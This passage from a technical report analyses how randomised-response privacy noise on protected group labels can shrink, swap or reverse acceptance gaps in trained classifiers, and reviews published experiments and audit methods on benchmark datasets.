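The widest gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.22, but groups 1 and 2 swap places. Both have rates above 0.46, and noise lowers the smaller group's rate much faster. The swap happens at ε of about 3, when only 9% of labels are false.

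With two groups this cannot happen, because the overall rate lies between the two groups' rates and neither rate can cross it. With more groups, two of them can be on the same side of the overall rate. The group with the more extreme rate then stops appearing more extreme than the other at some positive ε if its share multiplied by its distance from the overall rate is smaller than the other group's. Here the products are 0.05 × 0.44 = 0.022 for group 1 and 0.45 × 0.24 = 0.108 for group 2.

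The swap also affects decisions. Under the majority rule, the baseline model accepts groups 1 and 2 and rejects group 3. When ε is below ln 3 (about 1.10), the noised rate for group 1 is below one half, so the model rejects that group but still accepts group 2. The noise creates a conditional gap between two groups that the baseline model treated alike, which is impossible with only two groups.

At ε = 1, the noised rate for group 1 is 0.495. The margin is so narrow that with 1,000 records the outcome would depend largely on chance. At ε = 0.5, the rate is 0.47.

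A fixed cutoff still prevents a full reversal within one profile. Every noised rate moves towards the overall rate. If the overall rate is below the cutoff, noise can only turn acceptances into rejections, and if it is above the cutoff, noise can only turn rejections into acceptances. Noise therefore can't make the model start rejecting one group and start accepting another at the same profile.

Ranking applicants for a fixed number of places removes even that protection. If the firm has places for 45% of these applicants and uses true labels, it accepts everyone in group 1 and fills the remaining places with 89% of group 2. With ε below 3, group 2 ranks first and takes every place. With two groups, ranking prevented any such change among people with the same profile.

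### A reversal without a proxy

When the firm has two profiles, the overall acceptance gap can reverse even when every group has the same mix of profiles. In this constructed example, the groups have the same shares as before, and 60% of each group has profile 1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired at profile 1 | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Hired at profile 2 | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Baseline model accepts | 100% | 60% | 0% |
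| Model trained at ε = 1 accepts | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The gap between groups 1 and 2 goes from +0.40 to −0.60. There is no proxy, and uniform discrimination holds for every pair of groups, because group 1 has the highest hiring rate and group 3 the lowest at both profiles. Makhlouf and Arcolezi's theorem for independent features therefore doesn't extend to three groups.

The usual summary for several groups is the widest absolute gap between any two of them. It falls from 1.00 to 0.60, which would look like progress, even though the firm now rejects everyone in the group with the best hiring record. To detect the change, an auditor would have to compute the signed difference in acceptance rates between each pair of groups or list every group's rate.

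### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists described this effect long before anyone studied it in classifiers. They sort people by level of exposure to a hazard and misplace some of them. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, constructed examples in which these errors were unrelated to who became ill, yet the estimated effect at an intermediate level could be larger than the true one or reversed. In two of their examples the whole trend reversed, so that more exposure appeared to mean less disease.

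Errors in assigning people to ordered exposure levels can create a curve that rises and then falls, even when the true risk only rises. Delpizzo (1992), in *An apparently incongruous exposure-response relationship resulting from the use of job description*, supported this empirically by comparing exposure estimated from job descriptions with direct measurements of 40 people's exposure to low-frequency magnetic fields. Researchers might wrongly conclude from such a curve that the exposure doesn't cause the disease. The noised hiring rates in the three-group example follow the same pattern, with the middle group highest.

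The overall trend is harder to reverse than the order of neighboring levels. Weinberg, Umbach and Greenland proved in *When will nondifferential misclassification of an exposure preserve the direction* (1994) that the trend can't reverse if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the average outcome consistently rises or consistently falls with the true exposure, and the average recorded exposure rises with the true exposure. They also showed that a positive correlation between recorded and true exposure is not enough to guarantee this.

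Generalised randomised response meets the condition on recorded exposure. If the groups are income bands numbered 1 to k, people in higher bands receive higher numbers on average, because the label depends on the true band only through the extra chance of reporting it. If the hiring rate falls with each step down the income scale, a straight line fitted to the noised records will still slope in the same direction as one fitted to the true records, though two bands may swap places in the ranking by hiring rate. The result is of little use for race, because racial categories have no natural order.

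### Choosing the noise to shrink the gap in the data

Generalised randomised response gives every group the same chance of a false label. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh drop this requirement and look for the procedure that leaves the smallest gap between the groups' positive rates in the noised data at a given ε. They only consider procedures whose privacy level is exactly ε. Without that restriction, the best choice would be purely random labels, which remove the gap but carry no information about group membership.

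For two groups, the optimal mechanism reports the larger group's label truthfully with probability 1/2 and the smaller group's with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2. If the groups are the same size, either can be given the probability 1/2. The table compares this mechanism with randomised response for equal groups.

| ε | Labels true, randomised response | Labels true, optimal mechanism | Data gap remaining, randomised response | Data gap remaining, optimal mechanism |
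|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 82% and 50% | 46% | 35% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% and 50% | 91% | 61% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% and 50% | 100% | 67% |

As ε grows, randomised response approaches the true labels. The optimal mechanism never does, because half of one group always receives the wrong label.

When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's label becomes a poor indicator of membership under the optimal mechanism. With a minority of 10% and ε = 3, 69% of the people labelled as minority belong to the minority under randomised response. Under the optimal mechanism only 18% do, because half of the majority receives that label. The majority label remains more than 99% accurate. A model trained on these records will usually treat minority members as it treats the majority, which helps them if the firm favoured the majority and hurts them if it didn't. Group size determines whose label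 the mechanism randomises, regardless of which group is disadvantaged.

With more than two groups, there is no simple formula. The method searches over tables that give the probability of each reported group for each true group. It considers only tables in which a true report is at least as likely as any particular false one and the overall share of false labels stays below a chosen limit. It then picks the table that minimises the largest relative difference between any noised group's positive rate and the overall rate. Whoever designs the noise therefore needs to know each group's size and positive rate beforehand, which is awkward if nobody is supposed to hold the true labels.

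### Dataset S3 under the optimal mechanism

Neither paper applies the optimal mechanism to S3, but the calculation is short. Decisions can change only at profile 1, where the men's surplus is +0.14 and the women's is −0.03. The two groups are the same size, so the mechanism can keep either group's label at chance.

Suppose it randomises the men's labels. With p = 1 − e^(−ε)/2 for women, the records labeled "woman" have a surplus of −0.03p + 0.14/2. Since p is at most 1, this surplus is never below +0.04, so the model accepts women with profile 1 at every ε. The records labeled "man" also keep a positive surplus. The acceptance gap therefore goes from +0.40 to −0.34 however large ε is, whereas under randomised response it reverses only when ε is below 1.54.

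Suppose the mechanism randomises the women's labels instead. The records labelled "woman" have a surplus of −0.03/2 + 0.14·e^(−ε)/2, which is zero or more only when ε is at most ln(0.14/0.03), which is again 1.54. This version reverses the gap at the same noise levels as randomised response.

The two versions are equally good by Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's criterion. At ε = 3, both shrink the difference between men's and women's hiring rates in the data from 6 percentage points to 3.7. But the model trained on one version's records favors women by 34 points, while the model trained on the other's favors men by 40.

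### From fairer data to fairer classifiers

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also prove a theorem under which a smaller gap in the training data leads to a classifier with an acceptance gap that is no larger. This seems to conflict with S5, where randomised response shrinks the gap in the data but increases the size of the acceptance gap from 0.40 to 0.48. The theorem compares two training datasets and the classifiers trained on them, and it has four conditions:

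- Each group has the same share of the records in both datasets.
- Each classifier accepts the same share of people as have a positive outcome.
- The two classifiers are equally accurate.
- Each classifier is optimal, meaning that no other classifier with the required acceptance rate improves on its accuracy or its acceptance gap without making the other worse.

Under these conditions, a formula from earlier work by Kamiran and Calders gives

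1 − accuracy = 2s₀s₁ · (data gap − classifier's acceptance gap),

where s₀ and s₁ are the groups' shares and both gaps are absolute. If accuracy and the shares are the same for both classifiers, the difference in brackets must be too, so the smaller data gap comes with the smaller acceptance gap.

S5 meets the condition on shares, because randomised response leaves two equal groups equal on average. But the theorem doesn't apply to these models. The firm hired 43% of applicants, while the baseline model accepts 26% and the noise-trained model 70%, and accuracy falls from 77% to 67%.

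It is hard to see which practical models the formula would apply to. An absolute acceptance gap can't be negative, so the formula limits a classifier's error rate to 2s₀s₁ times the data gap. In S5 the data gap is 0.06, so the classifier would need at least 97% accuracy, but no model that uses only group and profile can exceed 77% on that data. For the Adult dataset, which is real data, Makhlouf and Arcolezi's published proportions imply a minimum accuracy of about 93%. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's own classifier reached 86.1%, apparently on the same version of the data.

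Their optimal mechanism also violates the condition on shares whenever ε is above zero. With equal groups and ε = 1, for example, only 34% of the records carry the label of the group kept at chance. The proof is also limited as evidence about reversals because it measures the acceptance gap between groups as recorded in each dataset, which for noised data means the noised groups, not the true ones.

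### The experiments on real data

The theorem can't explain how the mechanism performs in practice, so the case for the mechanism depends on experiments. In the main experiments, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh trained gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on the Adult data and on US law graduates' bar exam results. They added noise only to the training labels, tested on true labels and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

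With gender as the protected attribute, the optimal mechanism gave smaller acceptance and equal-opportunity gaps than randomised response, with similar accuracy. On the bar exam data, it nearly halved both gaps at weaker privacy levels. On the Adult data, the improvement was at least 2%. For attributes with five or ten groups, such as race or race combined with gender, the optimal mechanism did about as well as generalised randomised response at small ε and better at large ε. This fits the formulas, since at large ε generalised randomised response adds little noise while the optimal mechanism still adds a lot.

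Further experiments compared the mechanism at ε = 1 with two methods designed for fairness rather than privacy. FairProjection adjusts a trained model's predictions, and FairBalance gives training records different weights. The results are percentages, averaged over 30 splits.

| Dataset and attribute | Compared with | Measure | Gap, other method | Gap, optimal mechanism | Accuracy, other method | Accuracy, optimal mechanism |
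|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | FairProjection | Acceptance | 11.5 | 11.0 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| COMPAS, race | FairProjection | Acceptance | 26.8 | 24.3 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Bank marketing, age | FairBalance | Equal opportunity | 8.6 | 3.7 | 84.5 | 90.1 |
| Student maths grades, gender | FairBalance | Equal opportunity | 5.8 | 5.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| German credit, gender | FairBalance | Equal opportunity | 19.7 | 19.7 | 70.4 | 76.3 |

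The bank marketing result is the clearest improvement. The difference on student grades is well within the margin of error. On German credit the mechanism was more accurate, but the average of the true and false positive rate gaps was 20.6, compared with 17.2. FairProjection lets users choose a target gap, and Ghoukasian and Asoodeh compared it at the setting that matched their mechanism's accuracy. A user willing to lose some accuracy could choose a smaller gap.

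The experiments lack a comparison with a model trained without the protected attribute. Since the optimal mechanism keeps one group's labels at chance even when ε is large, much of its advantage over randomised response might come from hiding the attribute more thoroughly. If so, deleting the attribute would be simpler and would protect the label completely.

The reported gaps are all absolute values, so they don't show which group is disadvantaged. The gaps on the bar exam data halved, and they could also have reversed direction, though this seems unlikely. With five or ten groups, the figures give only the widest gap, so a small group could have dropped from the highest acceptance rate to the lowest even as that gap narrowed.

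## What experiments on real data have found

No published experiment appears to show noise on group labels reversing an acceptance gap in real data. In most experiments, the gap shrank but kept its direction. Some of this evidence is weak because some researchers reported only the gap's absolute value, which doesn't show its direction, and others tested only noise levels well below full noise.

### Four benchmark datasets

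Makhlouf and Arcolezi tested their theorems on four datasets common in fairness research. They trained random forests with default settings on 80% of each dataset, tested them on the other 20% and averaged the results over 100 runs. The noise ranged from ε = 16 to ε = 0.5, where 38% of group labels are false. They reported every gap with its sign, which shows which group is disadvantaged.

| Dataset | Group 1 and group 0 | Positive outcome | Gap without noise | Gap with noise | Main change in acceptance |
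|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | non-Black and Black defendants | low risk score | +0.21 | +0.15 | fell for non-Black defendants |
| LSAC | other and Black law graduates | passed the bar exam | +0.13 | +0.09 | rose for Black graduates |
| Adult | men and women | high income | at most +0.09 | slightly smaller | rose for women, from 91% to 93% |
| German credit | men and women | no default | no clear trend | no clear trend | rose slightly for women |

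The limit of 0.09 for Adult follows from women's acceptance rate of 91% without noise, since men's rate cannot exceed 100%.

The gap on COMPAS shrank because the model predicted a low risk score for fewer non-Black defendants, and Black defendants gained nothing. If the six-point drop applied across the full dataset of 5,915 people, about 140 non-Black defendants would lose a favorable prediction. COMPAS differs from the other datasets because of the pooled decision. Only 24% of its records have the positive outcome, so a model that cannot tell the groups apart will reject people with most profiles, and the favored group loses. About 94% of the law graduates passed the exam, and 82% of the people in this version of Adult count as having a high income. In those datasets the pooled decision is usually to accept, and the disadvantaged group gains.

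An 82% share of high earners is odd because most studies of Adult set the cutoff at $50,000, which only about a quarter of people exceed. The 2024 proportions look more like a cutoff of $10,000, which Makhlouf had used in earlier work. The COMPAS outcome is also unusual, because it is the risk score that a commercial tool gave each defendant. The forest therefore learns to imitate another algorithm, and its predictions don't directly measure who reoffended.

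Makhlouf and Arcolezi also calculated conditional gaps, using one feature per dataset as the profile. Among people in Adult with little education, men led by 39 points without noise and by 22 points with it. They give ε = 0.1 for the second figure, although their list of noise levels for real data ends at 0.5. The effect may have been so large because, according to the published proportions, women with little education had positive and negative outcomes about equally often. Their surplus was therefore close to zero, and a little noise could change the decision about many of them.

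People with the same education still differ in other features, so these figures are acceptance gaps within a subgroup. The theorem that noise cannot widen a conditional gap does not apply to them. On the LSAC data, one of these gaps widened very slightly at ε = 1. Makhlouf and Arcolezi attribute this to the learner's inaccuracy, but proxies among the other features could also cause it.

The results on the German credit dataset were unstable. Makhlouf and Arcolezi say this happened because the assumption of uniform discrimination fails for sex and credit history. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because those two features alone would produce no gap under the majority rule, and the published proportions do not show whether the assumption holds for the other features. Makhlouf and Arcolezi also suspect that credit history may be the wrong feature to use.

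The dataset is also small, with 200 applicants in each test set, about 62 of them women. Chance alone could therefore move even a 100-run average by half a percentage point or more between noise levels. Makhlouf and Arcolezi do not report that the gap reversed direction.

### Noise on several attributes at once

A year earlier, Arcolezi and colleagues had added noise to four attributes, including the protected one, because a data collector could otherwise guess a person's group from the other three. They tested seven noise procedures, including generalised randomised response, on Adult, LSAC and census records about public health insurance in Texas. They trained the classifiers with LightGBM, a fast implementation of gradient-boosted trees. They averaged results over 20 runs and kept the sign of each gap between groups, which shows which group was disadvantaged.

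On the Adult dataset, with an income cutoff of $26,000, the acceptance gap between men and women fell from 0.37 to about 0.34. Women's acceptance rate rose from 44% to about 48% of men's, and accuracy dropped by about one percentage point.

The gap barely moved even though the gender labels were close to random. One of the two ways Arcolezi and colleagues divided the total ε among the four attributes gives each a share proportional to its number of possible values. Gender has 2 values, race 5, native country 41 and age 74, so gender receives 2/122 of the total. Even at a total ε of 50, which they describe as almost no privacy, gender gets an ε of only 0.82 and 31% of its labels are false. At a total ε of 1, 49.6% are false. This probably explains why, under this way of dividing ε, the gap on Adult stayed slightly below its baseline at every noise level. The experiment therefore came very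 close to full noise on gender without a reversal.

In the Texas data, where the protected attribute was disability, noise widened the accuracy gap from −0.17 to −0.30. The gap already favored the group that Arcolezi and colleagues treat as unprivileged. So a gap can grow on real data without changing which group it favors, although this gap was in accuracy, not acceptance. The result is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which says that local differential privacy has no disparate impact on fairness.

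Makhlouf and colleagues compared adding noise to the protected attribute alone with adding it to several attributes together. They trained random forests on Adult and COMPAS, varied ε from 16 to 0.1, and averaged 20 runs. They plotted each group's rate separately, so a reversal in which group was disadvantaged would be visible. In one dataset, apparently COMPAS, the acceptance gap fell from 0.23 to 0.15 when they added noise only to race, and to zero when they also added it to sex and age.

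Adding noise only to race leaves intact the differences between the groups' profiles, which make a reversal possible. Adding noise to other attributes hides part of those differences from the learner, so adding it to the main proxies for race should make a reversal less likely.

The gap of zero may mean only that the model gave nearly everyone the same decision, though. The only features in the COMPAS experiment were race, sex, age and number of prior offences. Once the first three are nearly random, the model can distinguish defendants only by their number of prior offences, which differs by race. If it relied much on that number, some gap would probably remain.

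Makhlouf and colleagues also varied the cutoff that defines a positive outcome, using incomes of about $10,000, $26,000 and $50,000 on Adult. Noise mainly raised women's acceptance rate at the two lower cutoffs and mainly lowered men's at the highest, where few people have a positive outcome. The same pattern separates COMPAS from LSAC and Adult in the 2024 results.

One of Makhlouf and colleagues' findings may come closer to a reversal. With the lowest cutoff on Adult, the baseline model had similar false positive rates for men and women, and noise widened the difference. The accuracy gap at the middle cutoff behaved similarly. They conclude that noise amplifies disparity when the baseline model is fair. This could have the same cause as in the constructed example, where the acceptance gap went from zero to −0.30. Either gap reversed if it started slightly on one side of zero and ended clearly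 on the other, but they do not discuss the signs. They do not mention the acceptance gap widening in this way.

### Changes in accuracy

Carey, Bhaila and Wu (2023) examined whether noise reduces accuracy more for one group than for another in *Randomized Response Has No Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. In the experiments closest to this report's question, they used census records from California to predict income and employment, comparing men with women for income and white with non-white people for employment. They added noise to age, sex and race, with ε between 0.001 and 5 for each, and trained three kinds of model 100 times. Before training, they used the known noise probabilities to estimate the true proportions in the data, so their results are for noise followed by a correction.

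Carey and colleagues took the absolute change in accuracy for each group, and then the absolute difference between the two changes. The largest difference was 5.6 percentage points for income and 6.4 for employment. They call differences below 20 points negligible, a limit they take from the 80% rule in US discrimination law. But that rule concerns the ratio between two groups' selection rates, and it is hard to see why it should set the limit for a difference in lost accuracy.

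These differences are large compared with the gaps before noise was added. On the income data, logistic regression without noise was 72.2% accurate for men and 72.6% for women. The 5.6-point difference, also from logistic regression, is fourteen times that 0.4-point gap. The accuracy gap may therefore have reversed, or grown a lot in the same direction, and the published measure cannot show which. Because the measure takes absolute values twice, it can also hide opposite movements, and would be zero if one group gained five points and the other lost five.

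### Noise in the test data as well

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, flipped the recorded sex in four datasets with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. They compared 14 learners, most of them designed for fairness, and averaged ten runs at each noise level. Using true sex, they subtracted men's true positive and false positive rates from women's and averaged the two differences. The sign of this average shows which sex has the higher rates on average, although two opposite gaps can cancel out.

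The measure always moved in the same direction for the two ordinary learners, logistic regression and random forest. As the noise increased, it rose on Californian datasets about public health insurance and employment, a shift in women's favor. It fell on data about diabetes patients returning to hospital and stayed flat on law school admissions data. Both learners gave sex relatively little weight in the law school data, so the noise had little influence to remove.

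On the diabetes dataset, both learners were close to equal odds before the noise, so a fall from near zero means that the noise either widened a very small gap or reversed one. Ghosh and colleagues do not say which. A positive prediction means that the patient will return to hospital, so it is also unclear which group a higher rate of positive predictions would benefit.

The design makes these results harder to apply to privacy noise. Randomised response never reports the false group more often than the true one, so it cannot produce flip rates above 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues also say that the models received flipped labels when making predictions. If so, the results at a flip rate of 0.9 should match those at 0.1, because a label that is wrong nine times in ten identifies sex as well as one that is right nine times in ten. Yet Ghosh and colleagues describe gaps that rise or fall with noise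 and mention no turning point.

If the models instead received true labels at test time, training at high flip rates would teach them to treat men as women and women as men. That could reverse a gap for a reason unrelated to privacy.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers have not repeated the 2024 experiments with signed gaps. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh came closest, but report only the gaps' absolute values. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, apply randomised response to the sensitive feature during training to certify individual fairness, which concerns how a model treats similar people rather than how groups fare overall. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares fairness methods on synthetic data generated with differential privacy. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, study private training, which left some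 subgroups with accuracy close to chance.

The reversals that Rivas and Frank found on real data came from their cap on average scores, not from privacy noise. As they tightened the cap, the equal-opportunity gap changed sign in all eight combinations of model and attack they tested.

### Why no reversal has appeared

The next table lists the strongest noise that each experiment put on the group label, and whether its published measure could reveal a reversal.

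| Experiment | Highest share of false group labels | Could the measure reveal a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Makhlouf and Arcolezi | 38% | yes |
| Arcolezi and colleagues | almost 50% | yes |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | 47.5%, with only the protected attribute noised | yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 90% | yes, in the average of two gaps |
| Carey and colleagues | almost 50%, then corrected | no |

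Three of these studies measured signed acceptance gaps or each group's acceptance rate, and none reports a reversal. The use of absolute values therefore only partly explains the absence of reported reversals.

Too little noise may explain the 2024 study's result. At ε = 0.5, the decision at a profile changes only if one group's surplus is at least 1.65 times the other's. Some profiles with more evenly matched surpluses would need stronger noise for their decisions to change. But when Arcolezi and colleagues almost completely randomized the protected attribute in the Adult and LSAC datasets, the acceptance gap on Adult hardly changed.

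Counting those Ghoukasian and Asoodeh used, researchers have added noise to group labels in only about a dozen datasets, four of which are extracts from the same US census survey. With so few datasets, a reversal could be fairly common in practice and still not have appeared in these experiments.

The most convincing explanation lies in the data. A reversal normally happens only if the group the model treats worse has the better profiles. Makhlouf and Arcolezi publish each group's distribution of one feature, which allows a rough check.

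| Dataset | Feature value with better outcomes | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | few prior offences | 68% of non-Black defendants | 52% of Black defendants |
| LSAC | high undergraduate grades | 52% of other graduates | about 33% of Black graduates |
| German credit | past late payments or defaults | 42% of men | 29% of women |
| Adult | high education | 87% of men | 88% of women |

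In the German credit dataset, applicants with a poor credit history did default less often than those with a good one, although that row looks like a mistake. For LSAC, the better outcome is an assumption, because the published proportions for Black graduates are rounded too coarsely to show how pass rates vary with grades.

In the first three datasets, the feature favors group 1, which also has the higher acceptance rate in COMPAS and LSAC. In Adult, it favors neither group. In COMPAS, non-Black defendants have fewer priors, and they also receive low risk scores more often than Black defendants with a similar record. Noise can remove the difference in scores between defendants with similar records, but not the difference in priors. Other features could favor the opposite group, but the check agrees with what the experiments found.

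This pattern is probably common among benchmarks. Researchers choose these datasets because one group is clearly behind, and a history of disadvantage tends to affect both how people are treated and what their records contain. Reversals are more likely where the group that is treated worse has better records, for instance where women have better qualifications than men but an employer hires them less often than equally qualified men. Such a dataset may show only a small overall gap, which makes it unattractive as a fairness benchmark.

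### Models trained without the protected attribute

For a model that follows the majority rule, deleting the protected attribute has the same effect as full noise, so the next most relevant evidence comes from deletion experiments. Researchers usually run these to test whether a model becomes fair without data on group membership.

Removing gender from the Adult dataset did not reverse which group was disadvantaged. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) tested several learning algorithms with and without gender and found that accuracy and disparate impact, the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates, hardly changed. The ratio shows which group is accepted more often, so a reversal would have been visible. The paper's explanation is that other features are so strongly correlated with gender that the algorithms can reconstruct it. This fits the small effect that Arcolezi and colleagues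 found on the same data with nearly random gender labels.

Deletion has had mixed effects elsewhere. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) covers four policy settings in which a model picks a limited number of cases:

| Setting | Effect of removing the protected attribute on disparity |
|---|---|
| Education crowdfunding | fell somewhat |
| Student outcomes | fell somewhat, with a moderate loss of precision |
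| Housing safety | no change |
| Inmate mental health | grew somewhat on average |

In the first two settings, deletion did not fully remove the original disparity. The mental health result is harder to interpret because its description reports a larger disparity but does not specify which group was disadvantaged. Race may have helped the original models recognise patterns specific to the disadvantaged group, in which case deletion would widen the existing gap. Deletion may also have reversed the gap and made it larger than the original.

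*FairSHAP* found that the absolute acceptance gap on COMPAS rose from 0.14 to 0.21 without race, but this result is ambiguous for the same reason. It also conflicts with Makhlouf and Arcolezi's finding that the gap fell from 0.21 to 0.15 with noise. The two experiments may differ in the outcome they predict or in the learner, and signed gaps from both would help explain the conflict.

Evidence from lending clearly shows which groups a model favors, although it mostly concerns errors in predicted risk. The audit of a US fintech lender mentioned earlier, covering about 80,000 personal loans, found that its model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. Adding race and gender to the model could correct both errors, so leaving them out makes the predictions too favorable for one disadvantaged group and too unfavorable for another.

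Errors of this kind do not determine which group is approved more often. A model can overestimate women's risk and still approve a larger share of women than of men if women's other features are good enough. But the audit's approval estimates, given earlier, match these errors, since deletion raises approvals for Black borrowers and lowers them for women.

A second lending study suggests the same for women. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* uses a large public dataset from a global fintech lender to simulate different legal rules on collecting and using gender. Ovchinnikov (2022) summarizes the research in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* and concludes that collecting protected attributes may reduce discrimination and increase profit.

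Lending data compared by sex may therefore be more likely to show a reversal than the usual benchmarks. If women repay more reliably than men with the same profile, a model that uses gender will treat women better at some profiles. If men also have higher incomes or longer credit histories, the profiles themselves favor men. Adding noise to gender would then remove only the women's advantage, which could shift the overall lead from women to men. At the audited lender, gender changes women's approval rate by only 1.5 points, so noise could reverse only a narrow lead.

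## Measuring a gap with noised group labels

A test on true group labels confirms that the reversal in dataset S3 is real. But many auditors have only noised labels, and comparing groups by those labels can also lead them to identify the wrong group as disadvantaged, even if the model's decisions have not changed. The remedy for such a false reversal is more data or better labels, rather than the different model that a real reversal requires.

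### The measured gap on average

Suppose a model accepts a share r₁ of group 1 and r₀ of group 0. Let q₁ be the share of people labeled 1 who truly belong to group 1, and q₀ the share of people labeled 0 who do. If the noise is independent of the decision, members of group 1 have the same acceptance rate whichever label they receive, and so do members of group 0. The acceptance rate is therefore r₀ + q₁(r₁ − r₀) among people labeled 1 and r₀ + q₀(r₁ − r₀) among people labeled 0. Subtracting gives

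measured gap = (q₁ − q₀) · true gap.

Under randomised response, q₁ = p·P(A=1)/P(A'=1) and q₀ = (1 − p)·P(A=1)/P(A'=0). Putting these over a common denominator gives

measured gap = true gap · (2p − 1)·P(A=1)·P(A=0) / [P(A'=1)·P(A'=0)].

At any ε above zero, the factor is between 0 and 1, so on average the measured gap shrinks but keeps its sign. For two equal groups, the factor is 2p − 1, which is 0.46 at ε = 1. For a minority of 10%, it is only 0.19 at the same ε, because most people with the minority label belong to the majority. The same formula gives the measured equal-opportunity gap if the probabilities refer only to people with a positive outcome. With more than two groups, noise can also swap the order of two groups, as explained earlier.

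An audit with noised labels can therefore detect a real reversal. At ε = 1, it would show the baseline gap of +0.40 in S3 as +0.18 and the noise-trained gap of −0.34 as −0.16. However, audits at different noise levels are not comparable without a correction. If a firm with two groups of equal size increased its noise by lowering ε from 3 to 1, the measured gap would fall from 0.09 to 0.05 even if the true gap stayed at 0.10.

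### The chance of reporting the wrong direction

The formula gives an average over many audits, but an auditor usually has only one. Suppose a model accepts about half of 1,000 people in two equal groups, with a true gap of 0.05. Even with true labels, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.032, so it has the wrong sign by chance in about 6% of audits. At ε = 0.5, the average measured gap falls to 0.012 while the standard error stays at about 0.032, so the sign is wrong in about 35% of audits.

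| ε | Wrong direction, equal groups | Wrong direction, minority of 10% | People needed to restore 6%, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 6% | 17% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8% | 23% | 1,200 |
| 1 | 23% | 39% | 4,700 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 44% | 16,700 |

An auditor who knows p can divide the measured gap by the factor and get the right size on average. But this doesn't make the direction more reliable, because dividing the gap by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The division also magnifies the sampling error. At ε = 0.5, the standard error of the rescaled gap is about 0.13, more than twice the gap itself.

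Rescaling can add errors if the auditor has to estimate the group sizes from the noised labels. With 1,000 people, a minority of 10% and ε = 0.5, the estimated minority share is negative about one time in 20. The estimated factor is then negative too, so dividing by it flips the sign of the gap. Using group sizes from a census would avoid this.

Reporting only statistically significant gaps prevents most false claims but misses many real gaps. With groups of equal size, ε = 0.5 and a 5% significance level, an auditor would announce the wrong direction only about 1% of the time, but would detect the real gap in only 6% of audits, compared with 35% without noise. Finding no significant gap is therefore weak evidence of fairness when the labels are noisy.

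### When the model receives the same noised label

The formula fails if the model bases its decision on a person's noised label and the auditor then measures the gap with that same label. In this constructed example, the two groups are equal in size and ε = 1.

| Profile | Share of men | Share of women | Model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | nobody |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | only people labeled "woman" |
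| 2 | 50% | 30% | everybody |

The model accepts 58% of men and 52% of women, so the true gap is +0.06. It accepts 45% of people labeled "man" and 65% of people labeled "woman", so the measured gap is −0.21. More data would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. The audit overstates the preference for women at profile 1, which follows the label exactly, and understates the advantage men get from their better profiles, which follow true sex. Drawing fresh noise for the audit would restore the correct sign, with an average measured gap of +0.03.

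Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, used this kind of arrangement. They flipped up to 40% of sex or race labels in four datasets before splitting each into training and test sets, so the test labels, which the models received as inputs, were noisy too. They trained random forests, support vector machines and logistic regressions, ran each experiment ten times, and averaged the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates.

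When Vargas and Delgadillo added noise only to the protected attribute, accuracy hardly changed. The measured gaps tended to fall slightly as noise increased, except on the German credit data, where they stayed level. Vargas and Delgadillo warn that noise may inflate fairness scores and make an unfair model look fair.

The formula supports the warning, since with 40% of labels flipped and equal groups, an unchanged gap would appear at a fifth of its true size. The measured gaps fell surprisingly little. One possible reason is that the models could use the noised label, which ties their decisions to it. Another is that the gaps are absolute values, so chance gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out over repeated runs. With 200 people in each German test set, a model with no true gap would still show a gap of about 0.08 by chance if it accepted 90% of good risks and half of bad ones. Absolute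 values also make it impossible to tell whether any measured gap switched from disadvantaging one group to disadvantaging the other.

### Systems that companies use

LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta all measure gaps between racial groups while limiting what anyone can learn about an individual's race. According to their developers' descriptions, none of the three systems trains a classifier on individually noised labels. The kind of reversal seen in S3 therefore doesn't arise in them, though measurement errors still can.

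LinkedIn's case is closest to the formula's setting. Osoba and colleagues apply randomised response to members' self-reported race at ε = 4.5, which gives 5.26% of the records a false category. This noise is weak, but it can matter for small groups. By the mixing formula for several groups, the measured rate for a group that makes up 1% of respondents would put only 47% of its weight on that group's own rate.

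Most of the error probably comes from elsewhere, since few members have reported their race. For the rest, LinkedIn uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on a person's surname and area into a probability for each racial category. Each member then counts fractionally towards every group. One team holds these probabilities and another holds the results of the AI system under test. They combine the data in encrypted form, decrypt only the group totals, and delete the individual records. LinkedIn rejected a simpler design that would have stored the noised self-reports, partly because it didn't want a lasting table of deliberately false race data.

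Osoba and colleagues checked the calculation on synthetic data with known gaps between neighboring ranks in 40,000 ranked lists. The encrypted results matched the known values to within 0.0003, and negative gaps stayed negative. The check shows that the encryption preserves the arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether errors in estimated race distort the gaps, because the synthetic race probabilities were generated independently of the outcomes.

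A comparison on real data is more informative about the direction of the gap. The system estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members hold senior roles. An earlier analysis based only on self-reports gave 34.6% and 33.4%. The percentages differ because the populations differ, but the rate is higher for white members in both.

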